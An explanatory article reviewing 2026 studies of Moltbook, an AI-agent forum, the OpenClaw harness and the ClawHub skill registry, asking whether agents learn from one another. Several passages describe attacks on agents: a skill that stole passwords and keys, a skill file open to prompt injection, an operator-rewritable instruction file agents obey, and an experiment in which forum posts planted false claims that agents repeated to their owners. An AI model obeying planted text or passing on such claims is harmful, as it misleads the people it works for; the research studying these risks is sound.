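# Skill-sharing forums among AI assistant agents, and whether the agents learn from them

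## How assistant agents pass skills and lessons to one another

Skill-sharing forums for AI agents are websites where software assistants, each working for a different person, post instructions, scripts and notes from their tasks for other assistants to read. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can send an email or start a program as well as write text. Its owner is the person who sets it up and gives it tasks, and its peers are other owners' agents. Moltbook, the first such forum to grow large, opened in late January 2026. Owners and agents can also download ready-made procedures, known as skills, from a public registry called ClawHub. Most of the agents on Moltbook run on the same free program, OpenClaw, so how a lesson passes between agents depends largely on what OpenClaw keeps and discards.

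### The always-on assistant

Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw as a personal assistant that its owner reaches through a messaging app. It went through two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, in its first two months, and by 30 January 2026 it had over 114,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, as the software developer Willison reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026).

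OpenClaw is a harness, software that gives a language model tools, memory and a work loop. It does not include a model, so the owner chooses one. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied 12 days of Moltbook posts in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, and list Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and open-source models among those in use.

Apart from its training, the model can draw only on its context window, the text in front of it when it produces its next output. OpenClaw assembles that text afresh for every call. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the context window of one representative agent, Corvus, on the version of OpenClaw released on 4 February 2026. The general instructions took about 9,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the tool descriptions another 8,000. Configuration files, the agent's own records of its Moltbook activity and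 Moltbook's current instructions brought the total to roughly 25,300 tokens before any posts were added. A typical post of 200 tokens then made up less than 0.8% of the whole, but that share is a poor guide to its influence, since an owner's one-line request is even shorter and usually decides what the agent does next.

The two configuration files that matter most here are the identity file, `SOUL.md`, which describes the agent's character and limits, and the memory file, `MEMORY.md`, which holds notes that OpenClaw reloads in later sessions. `SOUL.md` contains a line connecting the two: "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory."

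The assistant is "always on" because of its heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at intervals to work through a checklist without a request from the owner. In the setup that Dube and colleagues examined, the interval ranged from 30 minutes to four hours. OpenClaw has since moved the heartbeat into its general scheduler. According to its documentation page *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation gets an ordinary job named "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes by default. The page also describes an upgrade tool that converts old checklists into jobs of the same kind. The effect for an owner is much the same, but studies from early 2026 describe the older mechanism.

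### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025, and Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) sets out its parts. The one compulsory file is `SKILL.md`, which opens with a short header giving a name and a description and continues with a written procedure. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write the same thing as a tuple,

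S = (M, R, C),

where M is the main instruction document, R = {r₁, …, r_K} is the set of supporting resources, and C stands for the conditions under which the skill applies. In the folder format, the description in the header does most of the work of C.

An agent loads the parts of a skill in stages. At the start, only the name and description of each installed skill go into the context window. In Anthropic's example of a skill for handling PDF files, if the owner asks for help with a PDF form, the model reads the body of `SKILL.md`, which refers to a second file, `forms.md`. The model opens that file only because the task involves a form. The folder also includes a Python script that extracts the fields from a form, and the agent can run it without reading either the script or the PDF into its context window. A skill can therefore give an agent a working ability while using very little of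 the window, but the agent may run code that it has never read.

OpenClaw follows the same scheme, and its documentation page, *Skills*, gives the size of each list entry as about 97 characters plus the length of the skill's name, description and file location. At four characters to a token, an agent with 50 skills, each with 200 characters in those fields, would use about 3,700 tokens on the list. When the list exceeds its size limit, OpenClaw shortens or drops the descriptions first, and the agent can still search its installed skills. An agent may therefore never use a good procedure it has installed if the description is vague.

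### Moltbook and ClawHub

Moltbook looks like Reddit. Agents write posts and comments in topic communities called submolts, vote posts up or down, and earn a reputation score, while people may watch. To enrol an agent, its owner sends it a link to a file named `skill.md`. Willison showed that the commands in that file create a new folder among the agent's skills and download four files into it, so an agent joins Moltbook by installing a skill. The agent then registers and sends a claim link to its owner, who confirms ownership with a tweet.

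The skill includes an instruction to add an entry to the agent's heartbeat checklist. Under this entry, the agent should fetch and follow a file of instructions from Moltbook's server if at least four hours have passed since its last visit. The company that runs Moltbook can rewrite that file at any time, which changes what visiting agents do.

That operator is now Meta, Facebook's parent company, which announced its purchase of Moltbook on 10 March 2026 (Sobhan, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, 2026). Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reported that they were expected to start on 16 March and that Meta had not disclosed the price.

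Far more agents have registered on Moltbook than have been active there. Its front page showed 32,912 registered agents on 30 January. Three weeks after the launch, the site reported more than 2.8 million registrations, according to Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts over 61 days and found 175,036 distinct agents active on the site. Of those posts, 62.8% were commands for minting crypto tokens, which leaves around 815,000 posts of ordinary conversation.

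*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised on 7 October, provides the best available figures for late 2026. It covers over 4 million posts, 19 million comments and about 185,000 active agents. The number of posts had nearly doubled since Ayan's count in the spring, while the number of agents had grown by only about 10,000. If the two studies count agents in a similar way, Moltbook has kept accumulating text without drawing in many new participants. These running totals do not show how many agents still visit on a given day. Comments per post fell steeply early on, from an average of 31.7 in the first 11 days to 1.7 by the middle of February, when more than half of posts drew none, according to the companion study by Chen and colleagues.

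ClawHub has kept growing much faster. A Moltbook post from the site's first days reports that an agent had scanned all 286 skills then on the registry and found one that stole passwords and keys. That figure may be low, since Willison wrote on 30 January of "thousands" of shared skills. The companion study put the total at more than 3,000 skills in February, and the survey by Zhou and colleagues put it at more than 40,000 in May. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that their snapshot of 20 August 2026 contained 76,780 records, about 270 times the number in the agent's scan.

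A skill listed on a marketplace may have few or no users. Cheng and colleagues combined 124,425 records from ClawHub and a second marketplace, then discarded those they could not use. Of the 113,972 complete records, 43% had fewer than 100 downloads. After they removed duplicates and skills not written in English, 37,596 remained.

### What the agents post

The best-known example of a shared skill is a Moltbook post titled "Built an email-to-podcast skill today". Its author is the agent of a family physician who receives a daily medical newsletter by email and wanted to hear it as a podcast while commuting, so the agent and the physician built a skill to convert it. The post collected 2,413 upvotes and 76,384 comments. Those counts could have come from a small number of readers, because Dube and colleagues found that the most active 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments in their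 data.

Other posts share a way of working without attaching a skill. One of the earliest favourites collected in *Best Of Moltbook*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is a post in Chinese about context compression, in which a harness summarises a long session to fit the context window. The agent wrote that it kept forgetting things and had registered a second Moltbook account after losing track of the first. It listed its tips for coping and asked whether others had better ones.

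A third example, "150 runs later", describes a work routine. Every 15 minutes a timer starts the agent, which reads a plan, takes the next unfinished item, does the work, ticks the item off and writes a log entry. When the list runs out, the agent writes a new plan. The title describes this as a recursive self-improvement loop, but the part of the post that Chen and colleagues quote is closer to a to-do list that the agent refills. The post appeared in mid-February, when the forum was quieter, and drew 26 comments, which was a lot by then.

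Two submolts, todayilearned and builds, exist largely for this sort of exchange, and a third, agents, is also devoted to technical matters. In todayilearned, Willison found an agent's account of how it had learned to operate its owner's Android phone from a remote server, with a link to a setup guide that Willison judged "really useful". The owner had installed the necessary skill, so people do some of the passing on. The dedicated communities are small, though. In the first sample that Chen and colleagues analysed, 126 of the 28,683 posts were in todayilearned, while 76% were in the catch-all submolt, general.

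The measured share of skill-sharing posts on Moltbook depends on the word list used to find them. Chen and colleagues searched titles for terms such as "skill", "tutorial" and "how-to", and classed 6% of posts in that first sample as procedural. The broader list in their companion study matched 15% of posts in the opening phase and 18% by mid-February. Procedural posts in the first sample drew more discussion than posts on concepts and theory, averaging 181 comments compared with 44.

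Astral Codex Ten raises the question of why one agent would know a trick that another does not, given that most of these agents run on the same few models. The most likely reason is that their owners give them different jobs. The physician's agent, for example, was no different from its peers until someone asked it for a podcast.

### Three routes to a peer

Suppose a second agent, whose owner also subscribes to a daily newsletter, comes across the email-to-podcast post. The lesson can reach that agent in three ways, which differ in how long the lesson lasts and what a researcher could later find.

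The peer may simply read the post. On a scheduled visit, it fetches a list of posts from Moltbook, and the text, cut off at 4,000 characters, enters its context window. While the text is there, it can influence what the agent does next, such as commenting on the post or suggesting something to its owner. In the version of OpenClaw that Dube and colleagues inspected, the program discarded the session's text after each cycle and saved nothing from the feed unless the agent wrote it down. They call this limit "goldfish-horizon cognition".

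Later versions of OpenClaw run the default scheduled check inside the agent's main conversation, so a post may stay in view until OpenClaw summarises or resets that conversation. With an optional setting, the agent can also search transcripts of old sessions. A researcher looking for evidence that an agent read a post can use the public, timestamped record of comments and votes, and perhaps a session transcript on the owner's computer. An agent that reads without responding leaves nothing on the site for outsiders to examine.

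The second route is a note that the agent saves. Some agents announce that they are saving one, and Chen and colleagues quote a comment that reads "Saving this to my local learnings". Such a comment doesn't prove that the note exists, but checking the agent's disk would show whether it does, since "the model only remembers what gets saved to disk", according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*.

How long OpenClaw keeps loading the note automatically depends on which file it is in. OpenClaw keeps a dated file for each day and loads today's and yesterday's when the owner starts a fresh session. Once a note is older than that, the agent has to search for it. OpenClaw loads `MEMORY.md` at the start of every session, so an entry there stays available until someone removes it. If the file is too long, the model receives only a shortened version.

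Getting a lesson from Moltbook into `MEMORY.md` has become harder during 2026. OpenClaw has a background process, called dreaming, that moves useful material there from the daily notes. OpenClaw's *Provenance* describes a filter on this process. Once an agent has received a result from the network, OpenClaw marks everything the agent writes in the rest of that turn as untrusted, and dreaming leaves untrusted material out. An agent with the right permissions can still write to the file directly, but if OpenClaw's records then class the whole file as untrusted, OpenClaw leaves it out of the automatic context and logs a warning. These rules are meant to stop poisoned memories, but they probably also stop many harmless tips.

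A note is far better evidence for a researcher than a comment, because it has a date and wording that the researcher can compare with the original post. OpenClaw's diagnostic tool also lists the time and session of the last recorded change to a withheld file. But the notes are hard to access because they are stored on owners' private machines. A note also tends to contain less information than the original skill. For example, "Newsletters can be turned into podcasts" preserves the idea, but the peer would have to work out the procedure again.

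The third route is installation, which copies the procedure itself. If the physician's agent had published its folder on ClawHub, the peer or its owner could install it with one command. The files would go into the `skills` folder of the peer's workspace or into a folder shared by every agent on the machine. From its next turn, the peer would have the skill's name and description in its context window, and a request for something to listen to on the train could lead it to open `SKILL.md` and run the scripts. The skill stays installed until someone removes it, though an update can replace its contents.

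This route leaves the clearest record. OpenClaw tracks what came from the registry in a workspace file named `.clawhub/lock.json`, and each installed skill has its own `.clawhub/origin.json`, which records the registry and the version. A researcher with access to the machine could therefore establish exactly which text the peer received.

It is harder to show that an agent has used a skill than that it has received one. OpenClaw's documentation separates three conditions: the program has found the skill, the machine has what the skill requires, and the agent's settings allow the agent to see it. An email-to-podcast skill would meet the first condition but fail the second if the machine lacked the audio program it needs. Even a skill that meets all three does nothing until a task requires it, so only a transcript in which the agent opens the skill's file can prove use.

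The routes can also be combined. After reading the post, the peer might write its own skill in Skill Workshop, an OpenClaw feature that lets an agent save and revise procedures for itself. That skill would last as long as an installed one, and OpenClaw would keep its earlier versions. But it would have no ClawHub record, and unless the peer had noted where the idea came from, only the timing and wording would connect the skill to the physician's agent.

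### Three senses of "learning"

Whether the agents learn from one another depends on what counts as learning, and Chen and colleagues distinguish three senses. The weakest concerns discourse, where the agents talk like people learning from each other, with one explaining a point and another confirming or extending it. The second is operational adaptation, in which an agent changes its behaviour because of an interaction, for example by saving information to a memory file. The most demanding is cognitive learning, which involves genuine understanding or acquiring a skill.

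Their own evidence concerns the first sense, discourse that resembles learning. They report some signs of the second, operational adaptation, in agents that refer back to earlier posts, and make no claim about the third, understanding. The three routes help explain why. An agent can produce discourse that resembles learning by reading a post once and leaving an appreciative comment, and millions of such comments are public. The files that would demonstrate operational adaptation are mostly private. No file could settle whether the agents understand, because the answer depends on what one thinks understanding is.

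Functional learning, meaning a lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by information from another agent, is a working definition that avoids this last dispute. It resembles operational adaptation, but a saved note or an unused folder is not enough. In the physician's case, the peer would have to produce a podcast for its own owner some days later, and there would need to be reason to think that it would have done the job differently, or not at all, without the post.

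## The view that agents are teaching one another

Eason Chen of Carnegie Mellon University, Ce Guan and several co-authors have made the fullest case that Moltbook is a real learning community. They published two studies of the site in February 2026 and defended their reading in a third paper in March. The smaller study, *When OpenClaw AI Agents Teach Each Other*, sorted 28,683 posts by topic and coded 138 comments by hand. The larger one covers 231,080 posts and 1.55 million comments. Both assess agents with the measures that education researchers use for people who learn from their peers.

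### A learning web without a school

The larger study takes its main idea from Ivan Illich, whose 1971 book *Deschooling Society* imagined replacing schools with "learning webs", where people who want to learn something find people who can teach it, with no institution in between. Chen and colleagues argue that the agents have all three parts of such a web. ClawHub gives them useful objects to learn from, the forum lets them trade know-how, and the submolts bring together agents with the same interests, all without a designed curriculum.

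A cycle of practice, exchange and discussion is supposed to keep the web going. An agent works out how to do something while working for its owner. It shares the result as a skill that others can install, and it discusses the experience on a forum, where other agents find ideas to try in their own work. The main strength of this view is that agents would have something to teach one another, because their owners' jobs differ. The view also requires fairly little of Moltbook, since a post could be useful merely by leading another agent to a good skill on ClawHub.

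The best examples of the cycle come from the March paper, *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) followed Moltbook and several smaller agent forums daily for a month. One agent discovered that a shared skill file was vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that puts new instructions in text a model reads, and posted a detailed warning. Within 24 hours another agent had built and shared a checking tool, which others then criticised and improved. The physician's agent received advice on how its podcast skill split up text and adapted to the listener. Agents discussing when to wake their owners agreed that they should do so at once for money, safety or anything irreversible, and leave everything else until morning.

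The checking tool is the strongest evidence here because the second agent went well beyond an appreciative comment and did something it probably would not have done without the warning. But the paper does not report whether the agent's owner asked for the tool, or whether either agent handled skills differently a week later, as functional learning would require.

The paper's evidence on memory is weaker. On one day, three of the five top posts seemed to build on one another. Their respective claims were that memory files record events but miss the judgement behind decisions, that an agent had misled itself by rereading its own notes, and that forgetting improves retrieval. But agents with the same memory system are likely to run into the same problems whether or not they read each other's posts. Many agents also organised their memory files in the same way, but Chen and colleagues concede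 that OpenClaw comes with that arrangement. They relied on a single coder, ran agents on these sites themselves, and present the paper as an argument rather than as findings.

Matching agents by interest is the part of the web that outsiders can check most easily, and Moltbook does it poorly. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook up to 31 July with Reddit over the six months after it let users create their own communities in 2008. They grouped communities that shared unusually many commenters, then measured how similar in topic the communities in each group were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Reddit's groups averaged 0.609, against 0.344 for random groupings. Moltbook's averaged 0.426, against 0.347 for random groupings, so agents sort themselves by interest only a little better than chance. The content of submolts also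 drifted further from their names over the months.

### The pull of practical posts

If agents use Moltbook to learn, procedural posts should attract more discussion than others, and in the smaller study they do. Chen and colleagues collected 68,228 posts from 28 January to 9 February, removed automated posts about minting crypto tokens, and sorted the rest by type. The 1,755 procedural posts averaged 181.2 comments, compared with 44.0 for the 1,459 conceptual posts and 51.4 for the other 25,469 posts.

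A single post has a large effect on the first of these averages. The email-to-podcast tutorial had 74,403 comments when the team collected its data, nearly a quarter of the procedural total. Taking it out gives:

1,755 × 181.2 ≈ 318,006 comments on all procedural posts

318,006 − 74,403 = 243,603 comments without the tutorial

243,603 ÷ 1,754 ≈ 139 comments per post

Without the tutorial, procedural posts still average 139 comments, about three times the conceptual figure, so the tutorial alone does not explain the gap. A few other busy threads might explain it. The standard deviation for procedural posts was 1,847.5 with the tutorial and is about 520 without it, which is still almost four times the new average. Across the whole sample, the median post had 3 comments and the mean was 58.9.

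The larger study is a better test because it covers far more posts, and the gap in it is smaller. In the first 11 days, procedural posts averaged 47.5 comments and conceptual posts 20.9. By the middle of February, the averages were 2.2 and 1.9. Posts about consciousness and identity, which the smaller study did not separate out, averaged 40.8 comments at first and 2.4 by mid-February, slightly more than procedural posts. Chen and colleagues stress that procedural posts continued to draw more comments than the average post, and describe a resilient "learning core". The lead is real, but a difference of less than one comment per post is weak evidence of a community organised around skills. The smaller study's sample probably over-represents busy threads, since its posts averaged 58.9 comments, compared with 31.7 in the larger study's first phase, which covers most of the same dates.

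Both studies sorted posts by keywords in the title, which blurs the categories. The larger study's procedural list includes the word "how", which would match a title such as "How do I know I'm conscious?" Between 27% and 31% of its procedural posts also matched the conceptual list, while 42% to 46% of all posts matched no list. In the smaller study, the keywords agreed with human coding 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is good enough for a rough comparison of large groups, but a match shows only that a post sounds practical. The procedure in it may be wrong or missing.

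### What 138 comments can show

Chen and colleagues read the first 25 to 30 comments in each of five well-discussed threads, 138 in total. They coded 22% as validation ("This analogy is gold"), 18% as extension, in which an agent adds to the idea, and 12% as application, such as "Saving this to my local learnings". Another 8% asked questions, 7% reflected on the agent's own thinking, and 5% enforced norms, for instance by attacking spam. Comments in other languages, which had their own category, made up 9%, and the remaining 19% were spam.

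Validation, extension and application together account for just over half the sample, and some of the comments are substantial. When one agent explained smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, as databases with permissions, another replied that it used the same model in its work on business systems, where it treated outside services as databases with a login. This reply seems to be more than politeness, because it connects the lesson to a different kind of work.

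The percentages can't support much more than this. Twelve per cent of 138 is about 17 comments. Even if the 138 comments were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 17%, and the real uncertainty is wider because comments from the same thread are not independent. Coders agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.78, but the labels classify wording, so a promise to save a tip counts as applying it. The study also describes agents as validating an idea before they extend it, as good human learners do. The smart-contract thread follows that order, but totals of 22% and 18% do not show how often other threads did.

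Taking the earliest comments may also have skewed the sample. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that among Moltbook posts that received comments, the median wait for the first one was 55 seconds. A language model can read a post and write a reply in a few seconds, so the paper seems wrong to treat that speed as incompatible with doing both. Still, an assistant that runs every half hour or less often would rarely comment within a minute of a post, so many of the first commenters are probably programs that watch for new posts. These may be less likely than ordinary assistants to have work in which they could use a tip.

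In a later study, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) also view the comments favourably, describing the comment sections as a place for "collaborative validation and supportive feedback". They base this on automated sentiment scores for 5,839 comments, of which 49% were positive and 5% negative. These scores add little support for the view that agents are teaching one another, because generic praise from a spammer can score as well as a considered reply. The scores also seem to depend heavily on the method, since the larger February study classed 20% to 21% of comments as negative.

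Chen and colleagues have since softened their strongest wording. In the original abstract of the smaller study, they reported "genuine peer learning behaviors". In the revised version, they describe discourse that "structurally resembles peer learning" and warn readers not to take it as evidence of cognition or learning. They have no data on outcomes, so they do not claim that any agent did its owner's work better after reading a post. They accept that training data, prompts or the design of the site could have produced the patterns, and they estimate that people partly steered 15% to 20% of the agents. Dube and colleagues also accept the resemblance but attribute it to the way OpenClaw is built.

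### Telling, asking and answering

Agents on Moltbook mostly make statements, whereas people in online learning communities usually start discussions by asking for help. In the larger study, Chen and colleagues found 8.9 statements for every question in the first phase, 9.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. They counted a post as a question if its title contained a question mark, a rule that missed 13% of the questions in a hand-checked sample and wrongly flagged a few statements. Correcting for both errors would lower the first figure to about 8.

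The authors suggest that agents ask less as a community matures because questions bring fewer answers. But the share of posts that ask questions fell only slightly, from 10.2% to 9.3%, and in the first phase questions drew more comments than statements, an average of 41.1 compared with 30.7. (The smaller study found the reverse, probably another effect of its busy threads.) Agents could also learn from one another without asking many questions. People learn from manuals without asking anything, and an agent that needs a podcast skill could find the tutorial by searching.

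The pattern of replies is a more serious problem. About 93% of comments answered only the original post, and 7% answered another comment, compared with 30% to 50% on Reddit. The study's term for this is "parallel monologue". It draws on a theory of knowledge building in which members of a group improve an idea by challenging and revising one another's versions of it, which they cannot do through parallel comments. The share of replies that agents addressed to themselves also rose, from 6.2% to 13.6%. The reply pattern is strong evidence against the claim that agents build knowledge together, but much weaker evidence against the simpler claim that an agent can pick up a procedure from a post.

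The 93% figure may be somewhat too high for the busiest threads, because Moltbook supplied at most the first 100 comments on each post and early comments are more likely to address the post itself. But the pattern held in the final phase, when few discussions were long enough for the limit to matter. In later data, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found some nesting in the longer discussions. Of those with at least 25 comments, only 13.2% were completely flat, and the longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep. Discussions became wider as they grew, but hardly any deeper.

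Agents seldom comment on each other's posts in return, either. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) mapped 18,881 agents connected by comments up to 14 April and found 1,774 pairs in which each had commented on the other's posts. The archive is missing many comments, so the real number is higher, but Di Ciocco and colleagues had a much fuller dataset and also found mostly one-way exchanges.

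ColonistOne, an agent that had registered on more than 130 agent platforms, proposed a more direct test, quoted in the March paper: "Has anyone on your platform ever changed their mind?" Neither February study looked for this, though they could have done so using the public threads.

### The rise and fall of discussion

Chen and colleagues divided Moltbook's first three weeks into an opening surge, a spam crisis and a quieter period. The figures below leave out spam and posts the site deleted.

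| | 27 January to 6 February | 7 to 9 February | 10 to 16 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 184,262 | 24,069 | 22,749 |
| Agents posting | 32,644 | 6,178 | 6,926 |
| Mean comments per post | 31.7 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Median comments per post | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Comment Gini coefficient | 0.889 | 0.707 | 0.739 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the comments are spread over the posts. If n posts have x₁, …, xₙ comments, with a mean of x̄, then

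G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The value is 0 when every post has the same number of comments and approaches 1 when a single post has nearly all of them. Moltbook's 0.889 is above the range of 0.64 to 0.74 that the paper cites from Panek and colleagues (2017) for six Reddit communities. The comparison is probably loose, because Panek's team studied how unequally people take part rather than how unequally comments are spread across posts. High inequality does not rule out teaching, since a lecture can teach many listeners with only one speaker. But it means most lessons on Moltbook had very little discussion, even at the busiest time.

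Between the first two phases the mean dropped by three-quarters while the median stayed at 4, so the very large threads had disappeared but the typical post still drew as many comments as before. The typical post stopped drawing comments only in the third phase. Late posts had less time to collect comments before data collection ended on 16 February, but this can explain little of the drop, because De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that most posts stop receiving comments within hours.

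The authors treat the spam crisis as a natural experiment. Between their two rounds of collection, Moltbook deleted 57,093 posts, 87% of which matched their list of spam terms. Spam then returned to about its earlier level, yet comments kept falling. They infer that novelty was fading and that agents were returning to their main jobs. The deletions make spam an unlikely cause of the continued decline, but the novelty explanation is less convincing. Agents visit according to their timers and instructions, so any loss of interest was probably on the part of their owners. The authors also mention platform limits as a possible cause.

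Moltbook still outlasted many of its imitators. More than 130 agent platforms appeared within weeks of its launch, according to the March paper, and at least 40% soon stopped working. Ayan describes a surge in activity when Moltbook launched, followed by a much lower but steady level. Gautam and colleagues recorded a median of 20,421 posts a day in March and April, with no visible change when Meta bought the site. That is about five times the daily volume in the last phase of the February study, but it probably doesn't mean that conversation had recovered. By their count, 64% of posts in the archive were about crypto, and the February study had excluded much of its crypto content as spam.

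Di Ciocco and colleagues found that from then until the end of July, the number of comments fluctuated around a stable level while the number of posts kept falling. Only about a quarter of the 183,565 active agents had ever written a comment. Few agents stayed long. The team sorted them into five-day bands by the time between their first and last posts, and found tens of thousands in the bands under two weeks but only hundreds in those of three months or more. On Reddit, the numbers were fairly even across all lengths of stay. A community of practice needs members who stay long enough to become experienced and help newcomers, and Moltbook has had few of them.

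The longest record runs to 6 October. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia report that by then the number of agents active each week had fallen by more than 90% from its peak of nearly 124,000, and only a few tens of new agents were joining each day. The remaining agents wrote roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. That is several comments per post, up from 1.7 in mid-February, so discussion has partly recovered among a much smaller group. They did not sort posts by subject, so it is unknown how much of this later discussion concerns skills.

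## The view that the exchange only looks like learning

An agent can write an admiring comment under a post and keep nothing from it. In 2026, Taksch Dube and Jianfeng Zhu of Kent State University, with two co-authors, made the fullest sceptical case based on this possibility. They collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments that 47,379 agents wrote during Moltbook's first 23 days. They agree with Chen and colleagues that much of this text resembles peer learning, but they explain the resemblance differently.

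People who hold this view use functional learning, a lasting change in behaviour, as their standard, and a comment can't establish this by itself. Praise such as "This analogy is gold" shows only how the model responded while the post was in front of it. A comment that extends a tip is harder to dismiss, because the agent has added something, but the addition may come from the model's training. The agent that compared outside services to databases with a login showed that it could apply an analogy to its own field, but it may have handled those services the same way before and after reading the post. To find out, a researcher would have to compare its later work with that of a similar agent that never saw the post.

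### How the prompt shapes the comment

Dube and colleagues argue that what agents write on Moltbook depends largely on what OpenClaw puts in the context window, an explanation they call Architecture-Constrained Communication. On a scheduled visit, the identity file comes early and posts come last, after the instructions, the agent's own records and the session history. In the situations the team modelled, text from other agents never made up more than 2.3% of the context.

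The simplest of the framework's four mechanisms is "production pathways", in which agents write about whatever their files describe, mostly themselves and their tasks. By the team's count, topics in which agents discuss themselves made up 10.4% of post topics but 21.3% of posts. One analyst coded a sample of 300 posts and found that 103 concerned the agent's own work. This focus does not prevent learning, since a peer might find an account of another agent's work useful.

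A post affects what an agent writes only while the post is in its context window, a mechanism called "ephemeral conditioning" that counts against learning. On every visit, the agent also fetches Moltbook's instructions to "upvote generously" and to put engagement ahead of writing new posts. So it always has a reason to comment but little memory of earlier discussions to draw on. The team attributes both the bland comments and the flat threads to this combination.

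"Premise-driven self-reasoning" accounts for the many anxious posts about memory and identity. The agent's identity file states that it wakes up fresh each session, and a model trained on human writing about death and forgetting can easily elaborate on that. One agent wrote that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember". When several agents worry about forgetting in the same week, they may be drawing on their shared template rather than on one another's posts.

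The last mechanism, "generative reasoning", covers ideas that no file supplies. After an agent scanned ClawHub's skills and found one that stole passwords, another agent proposed that every skill should carry a record of who wrote, checked and vouched for it. It compared this to the Islamic tradition of hadith, in which a saying is only as trustworthy as the chain of people who passed it on. The team's explanation is that cues in the context window activated knowledge from training. That may be right, but the proposal also responded to a peer's discovery and added a remedy, which Chen and colleagues would call an extension. Including this mechanism lets the framework fit almost any post, which makes it hard to refute.

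The team's argument about position is also weaker than it looks. They say identity files have extra influence because they come early, and cite *Lost in the Middle*. But that study found that models use information at both the beginning and the end of a long input better than information in between. A freshly fetched post is near the end, so it should have an advantage too.

### What the harness cuts and keeps

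A 4,000-character limit on tool results restricts what an agent can take from the forum. A tool result is the text that the harness passes to the model after an action such as fetching a page. At about four characters per token, the limit allows about 1,000 tokens, or five posts of 200 tokens each, so a long tutorial with a script may not fit.

Dube and colleagues attribute this limit to the platform without saying how it works. OpenClaw's *Session pruning* describes a setting with the same figure, which may be the source of the limit. Under this setting, OpenClaw shortens old tool results once a waiting time has passed and the context window is about 30% full. By default, it keeps the first and last 1,500 characters of a long result, with a ceiling of 4,000 for the two parts together. It does not shorten anything in the agent's three most recent turns. If this is the limit, the agent sees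 the whole tutorial at first and loses the middle later. The setting is off by default for models from companies other than Anthropic. Installing a skill avoids the problem, because the full procedure stays on disk.

The sceptics' case depends more on storage than on the cut. Dube and colleagues inferred from how the software works that an agent rarely saves a post on its own initiative.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, measured how often agents save what they read on a forum. They built a private copy of Moltbook and had five OpenClaw agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, read posts containing nine false claims, which gave 45 combinations of agent and claim. When nobody asked the agents to save anything, they saved none of the claims. The true rate could still be a few per cent, and other models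 might behave differently, but the result is good evidence that agents rarely stored forum content unprompted.

The same experiment counts against the sceptics' stricter claim, made by Dube and colleagues, that a post can influence an agent only during the current call to the model. Zhang and colleagues used a version of OpenClaw from 24 January, slightly older than the one Dube's team inspected, and report that it already ran scheduled visits inside the main conversation by default. A post therefore stayed in the agent's context, at least in summary, until a reset. When false claims came with strong signs of approval from other agents, the agents repeated them to their owners later in the same session in 11% to 61% of runs, depending on the agent's personality and whether it could search the web. The period over which a post can influence an agent seems to be closer to a session than to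 a single call.

Before OpenClaw summarises a long conversation, it now runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save important context, which gives the agent another chance to save a tip. OpenClaw's documentation says this is on by default. But the ordinary scheduled check still does no memory maintenance, and the filter on untrusted material keeps most web content from being promoted to long-term memory. On default settings, the sceptics are probably still right that most of what an agent reads on a forum never becomes a lasting memory.

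### Default-mode completion

A language model writes by producing likely continuations of the text it has. Dube and colleagues use "default-mode completion" for a reply that is likely in this sense and nominally addresses the post, but adds no information. For example, a post titled "On Rest and Meditation for AI Agents" describes a cron job (a task that a computer runs on a schedule) that repeats a Buddhist mantra 108 times every morning. One reply reads: "The 108 mantra repetitions as a cron job is brilliant". It looks attentive because it mentions two details of the post, but it adds only a stock word of praise. The team reports that a single agent posted copied affirmations like this one between four copies of the same advertisement.

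Other comments are harder to judge. In "The Nightly Build", an agent recommends fixing one small annoyance at three in the morning while the owner sleeps, for example by writing a shortcut for a command the owner often needs. One agent answered, "Setting this up tonight". A model instructed to be engaged and helpful is very likely to write that sentence, but it could also be true. The wording would be the same either way, and the only way to find out would be to check the agent's machine the next morning for a new scheduled job.

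The concept therefore makes comments weaker evidence of learning, but it does not show that the agents learned nothing. It applies most strongly to studies that count promises and praise, since a model can produce both without changing its later behaviour.

### How much of the talk is empty

Dube and colleagues classed 62.3% of comments as low-substantive, compared with 4.7% of posts. To get the larger figure, they first used software to sort the English comments into 3,142 topics. For each topic they calculated

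duplicate rate = near-duplicate comments ÷ all comments in the topic.

They labelled a topic formulaic if the rate was at least 0.79, then gave every comment in a topic that topic's label. This classed 1,354,845 comments, or 47.9% of the total, as formulaic. They then added the 408,466 comments that had no topic, another 14.4%.

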